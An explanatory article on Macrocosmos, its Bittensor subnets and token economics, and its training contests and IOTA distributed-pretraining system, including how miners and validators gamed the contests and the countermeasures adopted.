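# Macrocosmos and decentralized AI pretraining on Bittensor

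## What is Macrocosmos, and how does Bittensor pay for it?

Macrocosmos is an AI company founded in 2024 by Will Squires and Steffen Cruz. It works on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for digital work such as training models or collecting data. The company's main project is pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Most developers of large models do this in data centers they own or rent. Macrocosmos sets the rules for strangers who do it on machines spread across the internet, and Bittensor pays both them and the company in newly created tokens.

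*Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer* (Weiss, 2025) traces the network to 2019, when that engineer, Jacob Steeves, adapted Bitcoin's mechanics to AI. Bitcoin's "miners" earn new coins for processing transactions, whereas Bittensor's earn them for AI computations. Both currencies are capped at 21 million coins. Bittensor consists of subnets, separate markets that each have their own task and rules for scoring work. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) puts their number at 128 in May 2026. Gaspar is a strategist at the crypto firm FalconX who also owns a Bittensor data business and discloses an interest in the network's popularity.

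### The path of one payment

Each Bittensor subnet has an owner, the team that writes the subnet's task and the code for scoring it. On subnet 9, Macrocosmos sets miners the task of training language models. The miners supply their own hardware. Bittensor is permissionless, meaning that anyone who meets the technical requirements can join without approval or proof of identity. Other participants, called validators, run the owner's scoring code on the miners' work. Each validator turns the results into a list of weights, in effect a proposal for dividing the miners' pay, and submits it to the blockchain.

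Validators may disagree, either by mistake or because one favors a friend's machine. An algorithm called Yuma Consensus combines their lists according to stake, meaning the tokens each validator has committed or attracted from other holders. For each miner, it finds the highest weight supported by validators with at least half of the stake, and lowers any higher weight to that level. Suppose three validators with equal stakes assign a miner 10%, 12% and 60% of the pay. Two-thirds of the stake supports at least 12%, so the algorithm lowers the 60% to 12% before taking the average. Validators who stray from the consensus also lose some of their pay. A single party that held most of a subnet's stake could still dictate the scores.

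Bittensor issues new tokens, known as emissions, with every block, about 7,200 times a day. Since February 2025 it has paid participants in the alpha token of the subnet where they work, which they can exchange for TAO. *Dynamic TAO* (Rao, Nick and 0xcacti), the design document for that change, allots 41% of the alpha tokens paid out to miners, 41% to validators and those who stake with them, and 18% to the subnet's owner. A new subnet pays out one alpha token per block, so its owner receives 1,296 tokens a day. Under this design, the subnet's customers and the quality of its models affect the price of those tokens but not how many the owner receives.

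### The founders and their subnets

Both founders had worked with the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind Bittensor's early development. Cruz, a physicist by training, was the foundation's chief technology officer and created the network's first subnet, according to OAK Research's *Macrocosmos* (2025), a generally admiring profile that carries investment referral links. Squires had spent more than ten years at the engineering group Atkins, where he led digital strategy and started an AI accelerator of over 60 people. He then advised the foundation on "Revolution", the upgrade that let independent teams run their own subnets.

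Macrocosmos dates its formation to March 2024. The engineer Brian McCrindle recalled in TAO Daily's *Subnet Magazine Spotlights Brian McCrindle, Explores Macrocosmos and Bitstarter* that a small group of the foundation's people set up the company while the foundation was moving toward dissolution in the name of decentralization. By mid-2025 Macrocosmos ran five subnets, more than any other team on Bittensor. They covered most of the steps in making and using a model, with scientific computing as a sideline. The token values below are OAK Research's figures for tokens in circulation in July 2025.

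| Subnet | Name in July 2025 | Task at that time | Token value | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apex | Running models to answer requests | $15.4 million | Still with Macrocosmos; now hosts problem-solving competitions |
| 9 | IOTA | Pretraining | $24.6 million | Still with Macrocosmos |
| 13 | Data Universe | Collecting social media data | $15.2 million | Still with Macrocosmos |
| 25 | Mainframe | Protein folding and other simulations | $5.2 million | Became Embryon by November 2025 |
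| 37 | Finetuning | Adapting trained models to particular uses | $4.6 million | Passed to Aurelius by October 2025 |

The company gave up two of its five subnets in the second half of 2025. Subnet 37 went to Aurelius, which uses it to produce data for aligning AI systems with human values, as TAO Daily's *Dissecting the Coolest AI Alignment Model Built by Aurelius’ Ecosystem* reports. The handover had happened by 29 October 2025, when Macrocosmos (2025) published an interview presenting Aurelius's founder, Austin McCaffrey, as the person behind subnet 37. TAO Daily's *Apex x Aurelius* describes a joint competition the two teams launched on subnet 1 in May 2026.

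It is less clear what happened to subnet 25. TAO Times' *Proposed Emissions Changes*, an undated newsletter that previews a November 2025 upgrade and so must predate it, reported that the subnet had taken the name Embryon "with competitive ownership", but did not name a new owner. The menu of Macrocosmos' *Subnet Status Update* still listed Mainframe in March 2026, though it may have been out of date. By late 2025 Squires was describing IOTA and subnets 1 and 13 as the company's only subnets, and by May 2026 Macrocosmos said it operated three.

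Squires explained the retreat to Kassab in *An Interview with Will Squires from Macrocosmos*. He said the company spent its first year testing what Bittensor could do at each stage of AI development, then concentrated on pretraining, with subnets 1 and 13 in supporting roles. Kassab, who manages a hedge fund devoted to Bittensor, did not question him further about this, but OAK Research had already observed in July that Macrocosmos was neglecting subnet 37 to rebuild subnet 9.

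The company may also have shrunk, although the available headcounts may not cover the same categories of worker. OAK Research counted nearly 35 full-time staff in July 2025. McCrindle spoke of about thirty engineers that autumn, while Kassab put the whole team at 24 late in the year. The company's website listed 21 people in May 2026. Kassab calls Squires "the founder", but the company has consistently named Squires as chief executive and Cruz as chief technology officer, with both as co-founders.

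### Meeting a payroll in alpha tokens

Until February 2025, Bittensor paid subnet owners in TAO, and validators voted with their stake on how much each subnet received. Rao and colleagues argued for abandoning that system because validators had little incentive to study a growing number of subnets and gained by voting for the ones where they worked, and because owners could offer them a share of revenue in return for votes. The Dynamic TAO upgrade replaced the vote with a market. It gave each subnet its own alpha token and a pool in which anyone can trade that token against TAO.

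If the pool holds *τ* TAO and *α* alpha tokens, the price of one alpha token is *τ*/*α* TAO, and every trade must leave the product *τ* × *α* unchanged. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 TAO and 50,000 alpha, so the price is 0.02 TAO and the product is 50 million. The owner then sells 5,000 alpha to pay salaries. The pool now holds 55,000 alpha, so its TAO must fall to 50 million divided by 55,000, or about 909. The owner receives about 91 TAO, rather than the 100 TAO that 5,000 alpha were worth at the opening price. The new price is 909/55,000, or about 0.0165 TAO, so the quoted value of everyone's tokens has fallen by about 17%.

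Under the original rules, the sale could also reduce the subnet's share of newly issued TAO. Each subnet's share equaled its token price divided by the sum of all subnets' prices, using a moving average to limit the effect of short-lived manipulation. If those prices summed to 1.4 TAO, the subnet in the example would have received about 1.4% of new TAO before the sale, and about 1.2% if the lower price persisted. This TAO goes into the subnet's pool and makes the alpha token worth selling. When Macrocosmos sells alpha through a pool, it receives TAO that the network has injected and that other buyers have paid in.

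OAK Research's July 2025 figures imply a price of about $13.70 per IOTA token, which would make the owner's daily share worth nearly $18,000. But a year of that share comes to about 473,000 tokens, more than a quarter of all the IOTA tokens then in circulation. The company could not have sold them through the pool for close to $13.70 each unless new buyers arrived at the same pace.

Squires addressed this problem in *On owner alpha, and funding the fire*, an essay Macrocosmos published on 20 June 2025. He wrote that hiring across Bittensor had stalled and teams were worried about payroll. Macrocosmos had sold none of its alpha during the first four months of Dynamic TAO, but had now chosen to sell privately to investors, including DSV. TAO Daily's *DSV Fund Announces Strategic OTC Investment in Bittensor Subnet Vidaio (SN85)* describes DSV as a hedge fund that invests only in Bittensor. Squires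 argued that the owner's share lets a team raise money without creating a class of shareholders whose interests might diverge from token holders', and that the pressure to hold tokens keeps interests aligned. He expected to rely less on private sales as the pools deepened.

Two readers replied to the essay, both with thanks, but its argument deserved more scrutiny. A private sale doesn't touch the pool on the day, so the price holds, but the buyer can sell the tokens into the same pool later. This postpones the selling pressure and may spread it out, which helps a company with salaries due, but doesn't remove it. Squires did not disclose how many tokens were sold or at what price, which holders would need to know to judge how much selling might follow.

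In November 2025, Bittensor switched from allocating new TAO by price to allocating it by net inflow, which is the TAO that people stake to a subnet minus the TAO they withdraw, averaged so that recent months count most. Gaspar explains that a high price could reflect money that had arrived long ago, so a subnet could keep collecting a large share even as stakers abandoned it. But the new rule also makes selling more costly for owners, because the 91 TAO in the example above would count as an outflow. Owners with revenue have an incentive to buy back their own tokens with it, and Gaspar reports that Chutes and Lium, two of the largest subnets, were spending most or all of their revenue this way. Other owners cut payments to miners, who tend to sell what they earn. In April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the tokens meant for miners.

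Bittensor's first halving, a scheduled cut in the issue of new coins, took place on 15 December 2025. Daily emissions fell from 7,200 TAO to 3,600, worth about $1 million at that day's price. Owners, miners and validators still received as many alpha tokens as before, because each alpha token has its own halving schedule, with the earliest cuts due around 2027. But the pools where an owner like Macrocosmos can sell those tokens now receive half as much new TAO.

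### Customers and outside investment

Macrocosmos has built several products to reduce this dependence by earning revenue from customers. In 2025 it was testing Constellation, an application that gave users a single interface to its subnets. They could order social media data through Gravity, explore the results in Nebula, ask Apex questions or submit a protein for simulation. The company also offers application programming interfaces (APIs) that let other firms' software use the subnets directly.

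Gravity has the clearest commercial terms of Macrocosmos' products. The company's *Subnet 1 Apex* documentation, as of November 2026, describes prepaid credits, monthly subscriptions, a charge per collected post and payment by card. It also presents Apex as a service for businesses and research laboratories that can state a measurable problem and want outside developers to compete to solve it.

There is less evidence of who pays. OAK Research named Rowan Scientific, a platform for molecular computation, among the first clients of subnet 25, but Macrocosmos' *Macromedia* page describes the relationship as a partnership to develop better simulation models, and the company has since given up that subnet. The case studies for Gravity feature an AI agent built for Bittensor and three other Bittensor subnets, which work on weather forecasts, sports prediction and authentic data. These are real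 uses, but the demand comes from within Bittensor, where the users' own budgets may also depend on emissions. OAK Research wrote that revenue from scientific collaborations went back into subnet 25 but gave no figure, and there appears to be no public figure for the company's total revenue.

IOTA, the system for training one model across many machines, had not yet found a paying market by mid-2026. Squires told Kassab that the company might sell models trained on the network or lease the network to organizations that want to train their own. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos Makes the Case for Liquid Training Over Bigger GPU Clusters* reported in June 2026 that pilot customers would come in the second half of the year. No report seems to have named one by early December.

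Macrocosmos also appears not to have announced a venture capital round. The only outside investment in it on the public record is the private token sales, in which buyers acquire a subnet's tokens rather than a stake in the company. Some of its staff have also worked on Bitstarter, which launched in the autumn of 2025 and lets TAO holders pledge money to new subnet teams. TAO Daily credits Macrocosmos with developing Bitstarter, but TAO Times calls it an independent project with Macrocosmos employees among its founders.

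### Who can change the rules

Since emissions are the company's best-documented source of income, whoever writes the emission rules has considerable influence over its budget. McCrindle described working under changing rules: "One day the emission structure changes, the next you're recalibrating your entire model." As of May 2026, three people with ties to the Opentensor Foundation, known as the "triumvirate", had the power to implement upgrades. A public quarrel in April concerned how much independence that arrangement allows.

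Covenant AI, a laboratory whose subnet Templar had organized the training of a 72-billion-parameter language model, announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, who had previously worked at the Opentensor Foundation, called the network "decentralization theatre" and accused Steeves of keeping effective control over it (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026). According to Dare, Steeves had suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets, removed the team's power to moderate its own discussion channels, retired its infrastructure without consultation and timed token sales to apply pressure.

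Steeves replied the next day that he had no ability to suspend emissions. He said he had sold some of his alpha in Covenant's three subnets because the subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all of their miners' pay. He said the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams and affected emissions exactly as anyone else's would. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said he did not understand the charge about infrastructure. He did not answer the claim that he effectively controls the three-person group that approves upgrades.

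Gaspar judges that Steeves dispelled many of the accusations, and adds that an AI system had written Covenant's statement. Neither point bears on the question Steeves left open. He also concedes in his defense that, under the inflow rule, a sufficiently rich holder can reduce a subnet's emissions just by selling, with no special authority. Covenant's exit was a harsher example of the effect of selling. It sold all its alpha as it left, and the prices of its subnets' tokens fell by as much as 40% almost at once. TAO dropped from $338 to $285 within two hours.

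Macrocosmos is close to the people involved. In the interview with Kassab a few months earlier, Squires had named Steeves as one of the company's advisers and called the Templar team "comrades in arms". IOTA continued after Covenant left, and Gaspar mentions it as one of the projects carrying on decentralized training. In February 2026, Steeves had presented a plan to replace the triumvirate with a rotating group of subnet operators and validators, with the aim of fully decentralized governance by the end of the year.

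After Covenant's exit he also promoted a proposal called Locked Stake, which would require owners to lock up alpha tokens for set periods to keep their subnets. This would protect holders from a sudden sale like Covenant's, but it would also restrict the tokens owners can use to pay their staff. Gaspar doubts that the lock would hold completely, since an owner could still raise cash against locked tokens through private deals.

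## How do its contests between miners work, and what have they produced?

Subnet 9 began as a contest in which each miner trained a complete language model alone, and nearly all the pay went to the miner with the best one. The contest ran from November 2023, a few months before Macrocosmos formed, until June 2025. Macrocosmos used a similar design on subnet 37 and, later, on subnet 1. A basic difficulty with this design is that miners must publish their models to earn anything, and anyone can copy a published model.

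### How validators pick a winner

*LLM pretraining* (2024), a white paper by Macrocosmos and other Bittensor developers, describes the rules as of that August. A miner trains a model within set limits on size and architecture, using any data and hardware, then uploads it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The miner also records the model's location and hash on the blockchain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, so the record establishes who submitted which model and when.

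Validators download the models and test them on text drawn at random from FineWeb-Edu, a very large public collection of educational web pages. Miners can read the scoring code, so a fixed test would have invited them to memorize it. The code first rejects any model whose output merely repeats itself. It then divides the sample into batches and measures each model's perplexity on each batch:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*)

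Here *N* is the number of predictions, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing blindly among eight options.

Next, the code compares every pair of models on every batch. The older model has an advantage, because the newer one wins the batch only if its perplexity is below (1 − *ε*) times the older one's, where the margin *ε* (epsilon) was 0.5%. With *n* models and *m* batches, each model takes part in (*n* − 1) × *m* comparisons, and its win rate *R* is the share it wins.

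A formula called softmax turns the win rates into shares of the pay. Each model's share is exp(*R*/0.01), where *R* is its win rate, divided by the sum of the same expression for all models. Dividing by 0.01, called the temperature, magnifies small differences, so a lead of five percentage points in win rate gives a model about 148 times the share of the one it leads. Macrocosmos put the winner's share at 96%. Validators smooth the shares over time and submit them to the blockchain, where Yuma Consensus combines them.

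Epsilon makes it harder for a slightly altered copy to beat the original. Suppose the leading model has a perplexity of 8.600 on every batch, and a rival downloads it, trains it a little further and uploads a version that scores 8.590. The copy needs a score below 0.995 × 8.600, or 8.557, to beat the original, so it loses every batch. If there are ten models and these two always beat the other eight, the original's win rate is 9/9 and the copy's is 8/9. After softmax, the original's share of the pay is about 67,000 times the copy's.

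Macrocosmos chose such a steep reward because demand for AI concentrates on the leading models, so it saw little value in paying for the second best. It wanted a small group of committed miners. In *A Dive into Bittensor's Decentralized Training Subnets*, Kassab and Bloomberg (2024) counted six miners on subnet 9 that December. They attributed the small number to the high cost of training a model before knowing whether it would earn anything.

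### Why miners held models back

Macrocosmos encouraged miners on subnet 9 to download the leading model and continue training it, provided they improved it by more than epsilon. This spared newcomers the cost of training a model from scratch. But it also gave the leader a reason to keep better models private, because a miner who already receives 96% of the pay gains almost nothing by publishing an improvement and gives every rival a better starting point.

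Macrocosmos itself described the most profitable strategy for miners, which was to keep one model at the top of the leaderboard and several better ones in reserve. It reasoned that the models would still improve quickly if two miners did this, since each would have to release a reserve model when the other took the lead, but it also called hoarding a design flaw. A fixed epsilon made the flaw worse, because a rival whose model was only 0.3% better than the leader's could not win with it and so had no reason to publish it.

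In August 2024 Macrocosmos tried a parallel contest for 7-billion-parameter models with epsilon at 0.1%. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and model size is usually measured by how many there are.) In early September it ended that test and introduced a decaying epsilon in all the contests, according to its release notes, *Releases*. The margin now shrank as the older model aged, so it did not protect a leader for long.

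Under the November 2024 settings, epsilon fell linearly from 0.5% to 0.05% over seven days. The rival with the 0.3% improvement would win after about three days, and the altered copy in the earlier example, which improved on the original by only 0.12%, would win after about six. The decay encouraged miners to publish small improvements but weakened the protection against near-copies.

Macrocosmos moved the lower limit four times between October 2024 and January 2025, from 0.1% to 0.01%, then to 0.05%, 0.02% and back to 0.05%, evidently without finding an obvious balance. The decaying epsilon also left the winner-takes-all reward in place. Company researchers Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) later named two core faults of the 2024 contest in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*: winner-takes-all rewards encouraged hoarding, and every miner needed enough hardware to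 hold a whole model. They were introducing a replacement, so they had a reason to stress the old contest's faults, but the first had already been admitted in the white paper.

### Other ways to game the contest

Some miners sabotaged the models they published. They could change the scale of certain parameters so that a model's predictions stayed almost the same but its training broke down when a rival tried to resume it. This let them meet the requirement to publish while keeping rivals from building on their models. Macrocosmos said it was monitoring for such models and staging its own attacks to learn how to detect them. By September 2024, it had banned models from subnet 37 if they could not be trained further, according to *September 12, 2024 Report* (2024), a company status report.

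Another problem was that clones could artificially raise a model's win rate, because it counts victories over every opponent, including worthless ones. Macrocosmos had argued in the white paper that nobody could gain by running several miners, since only one model could win. In October 2024 it changed the code to discard, before computing win rates, any model that could not beat all earlier ones even with epsilon at its lowest.

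In November 2024 Macrocosmos made all validators test models on the same random sample of text, where previously each had drawn its own. This removed one source of disagreement between validators, but a miner who worked out the next sample could train on it. Validators therefore began to wait before testing a newly uploaded model.

Validators could also cheat, by copying each other's scores. From September 2024 they needed an Nvidia A100, an expensive data-center chip, to score subnet 9's models, according to *Validator*, the company's guide to running the scoring code. But other validators' scores were public on the blockchain. Opentensor's working paper *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) reports that some validators on the network skipped the evaluation, copied scores and earned as much as honest validators or more. Repeating the latest consensus also avoids the penalty that Yuma Consensus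 imposes on validators who stray from it.

Opentensor proposed a remedy called commit-reveal. Each validator first submits a hash of its scores and reveals the scores themselves after a deadline. The hash includes a random number so that nobody can recognize a repeated set of scores. Until the deadline, a copier has only old scores to work from. Opentensor showed that copying can then pay less than honest work, but its proof assumes that miners' performance changes from round to round and that evaluation costs little relative to what a copier loses. In a contest with one winner, where the same model may lead for days, old scores are often still correct.

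A copier may also keep copying even if it earns less than honest validators. By default, a validator kept 18% of the rewards of people who staked with it, so Opentensor calculated that copying could remain worthwhile until it reduced returns by more than 18%. In December 2024, Bittensor released an encrypted version of commit-reveal, described in Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*, and let each subnet's owner decide whether to use it. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, still presents commit-reveal as the way for owners to prevent copying.

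### What the models achieved

Macrocosmos published results for two model sizes in August 2024. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu, two collections of web pages.

| Model | Parameters | WikiText-103 | RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 19.50 | 23.89 | 19.5 |
| **Subnet 9, 700M contest** | 769 million | 15.89 | 15.57 | 15.21 |
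| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 9.79 | 15.19 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 6.9 billion | 6.563 | 11.063 | 9.938 |
| **Subnet 9, 7B contest** | 6.9 billion | 7.084 | 13.648 | 8.593 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 4.93 | 9.113 | 7.178 |

The smaller of the two subnet 9 models beat GPT-2 Large on all three collections. Its lead was largest on RefinedWeb, which validators used for scoring at the time. It also came close to Microsoft's Phi-2, which is almost four times as large, but only on RefinedWeb. Macrocosmos considered this result remarkable, though Phi-2 was far ahead on WikiText-103.

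The larger model beat Falcon-7B on FineWeb-Edu, which had by then replaced RefinedWeb as the scoring set. Its perplexity there was about 14% lower than Falcon's, but it was 8% higher on WikiText-103 and 23% higher on RefinedWeb. Macrocosmos still concluded that its models were "matching state-sponsored models like falcon-7b across every benchmark test", which its own table contradicts. Falcon's developers had trained it mainly on RefinedWeb, which gave it an advantage on that collection but does not explain the WikiText-103 result. Mistral-7B beat both models on all three collections.

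These comparisons are also somewhat rough. Models divide text into pieces differently, which affects the average probability per piece, and the white paper mentions no correction for this. Still, miners did best on the text that determined their pay, as one would expect from the incentives, and Macrocosmos acknowledged that miners had no reason to train on anything else.

Macrocosmos responded by broadening the test. From January 2025, validators scored models on a mixture of 55% web text, 35% code, 5% scientific papers and 5% mathematics. *Subnet 9*, the company's guide to the contest's incentives, credits the mixture with bringing its models closer to the best available, but gives no scores. In March 2025, Macrocosmos added a contest for speech models.

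The white paper used baselines that were already old: GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Falcon-7B, which a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023. Macrocosmos cited the computing time needed for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that Meta had released a month before the white paper, but did not test its own model against it. As of late 2026, the results are only of historical interest. They show that a handful of anonymous, paid competitors could train a working 7-billion-parameter model, although much better models of that size were already available for free.

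Macrocosmos estimated that miners had earned about $5 million for all the models produced since the launch. This figure is what miners were paid, not what training cost. Meta used 1.46 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 8B, which would cost about $4.4 million at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Subnet 9's rewards were therefore not obviously a cheap way to buy a model of this size.

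The largest contest, for models of 14 billion parameters, opened in September 2024. It attracted five miners within days and by January 2025 accounted for 70% of the subnet's rewards for miners. Quinque and colleagues wrote that models of up to 14 billion parameters had outperformed "comparable industry baselines", naming GPT-2 Large and Falcon-7B. They cited the white paper, but it contains no results for 14-billion-parameter models and leaves them to later work. Falcon-7B is also only half that size. No table of results for the 14-billion-parameter models seems to have been published since.

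The closest thing to an outside assessment comes from Kassab and Bloomberg, who analyzed training subnets to decide how a Bittensor validator should vote on emissions. They said subnet 9 had matched the best available perplexity on FineWeb-Edu, but gave no figures. They also found a "significant gap" on popular benchmarks between the models from such contests and the leading models, and attributed much of it to a lack of attention to training data and the later stages of training. The winning models were public, but the miners who built them often didn't share what they had learned.

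### Fine-tuning, algorithms and molecules

Subnet 37 dealt with one of those later stages, fine-tuning a trained model for a particular use. Its first contest asked miners to turn the best subnet 9 models into chatbots. According to Macrocosmos' *Subnet 37 Competitions*, validators scored the chatbots on questions and answers that another subnet had generated. Later contests combined multiple-choice questions that subnet 1 generated from Wikipedia with tests of sorting words alphabetically, following a list of rules in a reply, and predicting web text.

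According to Macrocosmos' *Finetuning Subnet*, only the best model in each contest earned anything. The decaying epsilon applied here too. The tests ranked the entries against one another, so they don't show how the winner compared with chatbots from outside Bittensor. No independent evaluation of the winners appears to have been published before the subnet passed to Aurelius.

Subnet 1, now called Apex, has changed its task more than any other Macrocosmos subnet. In 2024 its miners answered text prompts, and several could earn rewards at once because users needed alternatives when demand was high. That September Macrocosmos added programming and web search. It soon admitted that the validators' tasks "were not effective at driving intelligence", according to the summary of an October post in Macrocosmos' *Language Models*.

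In March 2025, Macrocosmos experimented with two types of miners, an arrangement modeled on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to detect another's fakes. According to its *SN1, Apex*, the company did this because miners are more likely to exploit complex scoring methods.

By November 2025, Apex had become a host for competitions in which miners submit code or trained models. The first was for programs that losslessly compress the numbers passed between parts of a neural network. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Current Competitions* lists compressed size and time taken as the criteria, and says the best programs would go into IOTA, which has to send such numbers over the internet.

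Apex is still winner-takes-all, but Macrocosmos has changed how it discourages copying and hoarding. It hides a winning entry's code for a set period, so rivals cannot immediately resubmit it, and then publishes it. It also destroys a growing share of the winner's reward until someone improves on the entry. A leader who delays an improvement therefore loses money, which was not the case on subnet 9.

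In November 2026 the competitions included controlling a simulated humanoid robot, reducing network delays and assembling parts with a simulated gripper. The assembly contest illustrates the company's warning about complex scoring. Each evaluation runs a miner's control program through 64 randomly generated tasks and awards different points for seven kinds of step. Macrocosmos found that in one version no program could complete a stacking step by its own actions, and that two other kinds of step never appeared because their numbers rounded down to zero. It corrected both errors in the next version. The rules ensure that the same program gets the same score on the same tasks, but there seems to be no published test of a winning program on a real robot.

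On subnet 25, miners simulated how proteins fold. Macrocosmos began testing OpenMM, an open-source simulator, in September 2024, partly to make the results more reproducible. Reproducibility matters for scoring because a validator cannot easily check a simulation that gives a different answer each time. In April 2025 the company extended the subnet to docking, which predicts how a molecule such as a drug attaches to a protein.

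The partnership with Rowan Scientific followed in May 2025 and concerned neural network potentials, which estimate the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. These networks can replace much slower quantum physics calculations, but they need many examples of such calculations to learn from. Macrocosmos presented subnet 25 as a way to speed up their development and linked the work to drug discovery. Neither company appears to have published a potential trained with the subnet's output, or a laboratory test of a protein structure or drug candidate that came from the subnet.

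## Can IOTA train one large model over the internet?

In June 2025 Macrocosmos replaced the contest on subnet 9 with IOTA, short for Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture. Miners now train a single model together, each holding part of it. The largest model Macrocosmos has trained this way had 100 billion parameters, but the run lasted only two days and used rented data-center GPUs. The company does not appear to have produced a large, usable model with IOTA.

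### Why IOTA splits the model

Most projects that train over the internet use data parallelism, in which every participant holds the whole model and trains it on different text. Participants can work alone for long stretches before combining their changes, so slow connections matter less. The drawback is that each participant needs enough memory to train the whole model. The parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several times that for gradients and other records. An Nvidia A100 has at most 80 gigabytes. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) expected each participant training a 72-billion-parameter model to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, which have much more memory than A100s.

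IOTA combines data parallelism with pipeline parallelism, in which each participant holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. According to Macrocosmos' *Why IOTA is different*, a MacBook could train one layer while a company's spare H100s worked on others. But for every batch of text, data has to cross the internet at each boundary between participants, once in each direction. Quinque and colleagues put typical internet speeds at 50 to 200 megabits per second (Mbps), compared with 200,000 Mbps or more between machines in a data center. They estimated that the data would have to shrink by a factor of 100 to 300 for transfer times to be comparable to those in a data center.

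### One training cycle

A central program called the orchestrator directs the work. When a miner registers, the orchestrator assigns it a layer or a block of consecutive layers. The miner waits for the next full synchronization, copies the current weights from miners assigned the same part of the model, and starts training. Several miners hold each part, so batches can take different routes through the model.

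Miners on the first layer process the text and pass activations, the intermediate numbers a layer produces, to miners on the second. The last miner on the route computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text. Miners then pass gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change to reduce the loss, back along the route. In the launch design, miners exchanged these data through shared online storage. Macrocosmos later built a system for sending them directly between machines.

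Each miner updates its own copy of a layer, so the copies drift apart. The orchestrator sets a minimum number of batches and, once enough miners have reached it, calls for a merge that excludes miners below the minimum. If the minimum is 10 and three miners have completed 12, 10 and 7 batches, the merge uses only the first two miners' work.

Miners on the same layer then average their weights using butterfly all-reduce. This method pairs every miner with every other and cuts the layer's weights into one piece, or shard, per pair. Both miners in a pair download every miner's version of their shard, average the versions and upload the result. With 50 miners, there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 shards. Each miner transfers a little over four times the size of the layer's weights, however many miners share the layer.

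The merge loses a shard only if both miners responsible for it fail. If 5 of the 50 are faulty, 10 pairs consist entirely of faulty miners, so the share of shards that survives is:

1 − (5 × 4)/(50 × 49) = 99.2%

The percentage formula in Quinque and colleagues' paper gives the share that fails, 0.8% here, but their text and count of valid shards are correct. They expected training to continue normally with about 90% of the weights merged, so a layer could tolerate roughly a third of its miners failing.

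The duplicate work also helps catch cheats. A miner who uploads false averages will disagree with nearly every partner, whereas an honest miner will disagree only with the cheats. Two cheats could upload the same false average if they knew they shared a shard. Miners don't know who else has their shards, but on a permissionless network one person can run several miners and compare their assignments. Someone with 5 of the 50 miners would control 10 shards outright.

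Butterfly all-reduce checks the averaging, but not the training before it. To check the training, a validator secretly picks a random miner and reruns its work from the same starting point. If the results are similar enough, the miner earns points for every backward pass it completed, and the points expire after a set time. Unlike the old contest, this pays miners for the amount of work they do. But it stops them from inventing better training methods, because their results would no longer match the validator's.

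Rerunning work is slow, so a validator can check only a few miners between synchronizations. In simulations, Quinque and colleagues found that the network would probably need to synchronize several times an hour to keep scores stable without letting bad miners stay for long. Orion-100B, the company's largest run, later synchronized about once every two hours, although it had no untrusted miners to check.

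The primer also proposed CLASP (Contribution Loss Assessment via Sampling of Pathways), a method for estimating how much each miner helps or harms the model. The orchestrator sends batches along random routes and records the loss for each. A miner whose batches have unusually high losses is probably faulty or cheating. Quinque and colleagues tested this only in a simulation with five layers of five miners and no language model. The simulation drew losses at random around 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and raised both numbers by 10% if a bad miner was on the route. A bad miner therefore raised the average loss by 0.45, more than twice the normal standard deviation, which made it easy to find. The researchers expected real sabotage to do more damage than this, but a careful cheat would try to do less.

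Macrocosmos left CLASP out of the launch version of IOTA. The fuller demonstration it promised does not seem to have appeared. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* presented CLASP in June 2026 as part of the working system, but Macrocosmos's own account of IOTA's first year doesn't mention it.

### Compressing the activations

Activations are harder to compress than gradients because compression errors accumulate from layer to layer. Macrocosmos first tried inserting narrow layers between the stages of the model, which slowed learning considerably. Quinque and colleagues attributed the slowdown mainly to the disruption of residual connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input directly to its output. Without these shortcuts, gradients can fade before they reach the early layers.

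In April 2026 the company published a solution called the Residual Bottleneck Model, or ResBM (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026, *ResBM*). It places a small network called an encoder at the end of each stage. In the test model, the encoder compresses the 4,096 numbers that represent each token, or piece of text, to 32, a factor of 128. The miner sends those 32 numbers to the next machine, where a decoder expands them. The shortcut also narrows to 32 numbers, but they pass through unchanged, so gradients still have a clear path back. The encoders and decoders learn along with the rest of the model and add about 3% to its parameters.

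Aboudib and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens. It reached a perplexity of 21.77 with 128× compression, against 21.75 for an uncompressed model. They concluded that compression did not significantly slow learning, but the two models used different optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the parameters. The compressed model used Muon, while the uncompressed one used AdamW to match earlier research. Models learned faster with Muon in the paper's own tests, so the choice of optimizer may have hidden some of the slowdown caused by compression.

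A shorter experiment in the same paper compares models trained with and without compression, both using AdamW. After 12 hours and roughly 330 million tokens, the loss was 4.05 with 128× compression and 3.86 without. The compressed model's perplexity was about 21% higher, even though it had processed slightly more text. The gap might close with further training, since the uncompressed model also led early in the longer experiment. The paper does not include a long comparison with the same optimizer.

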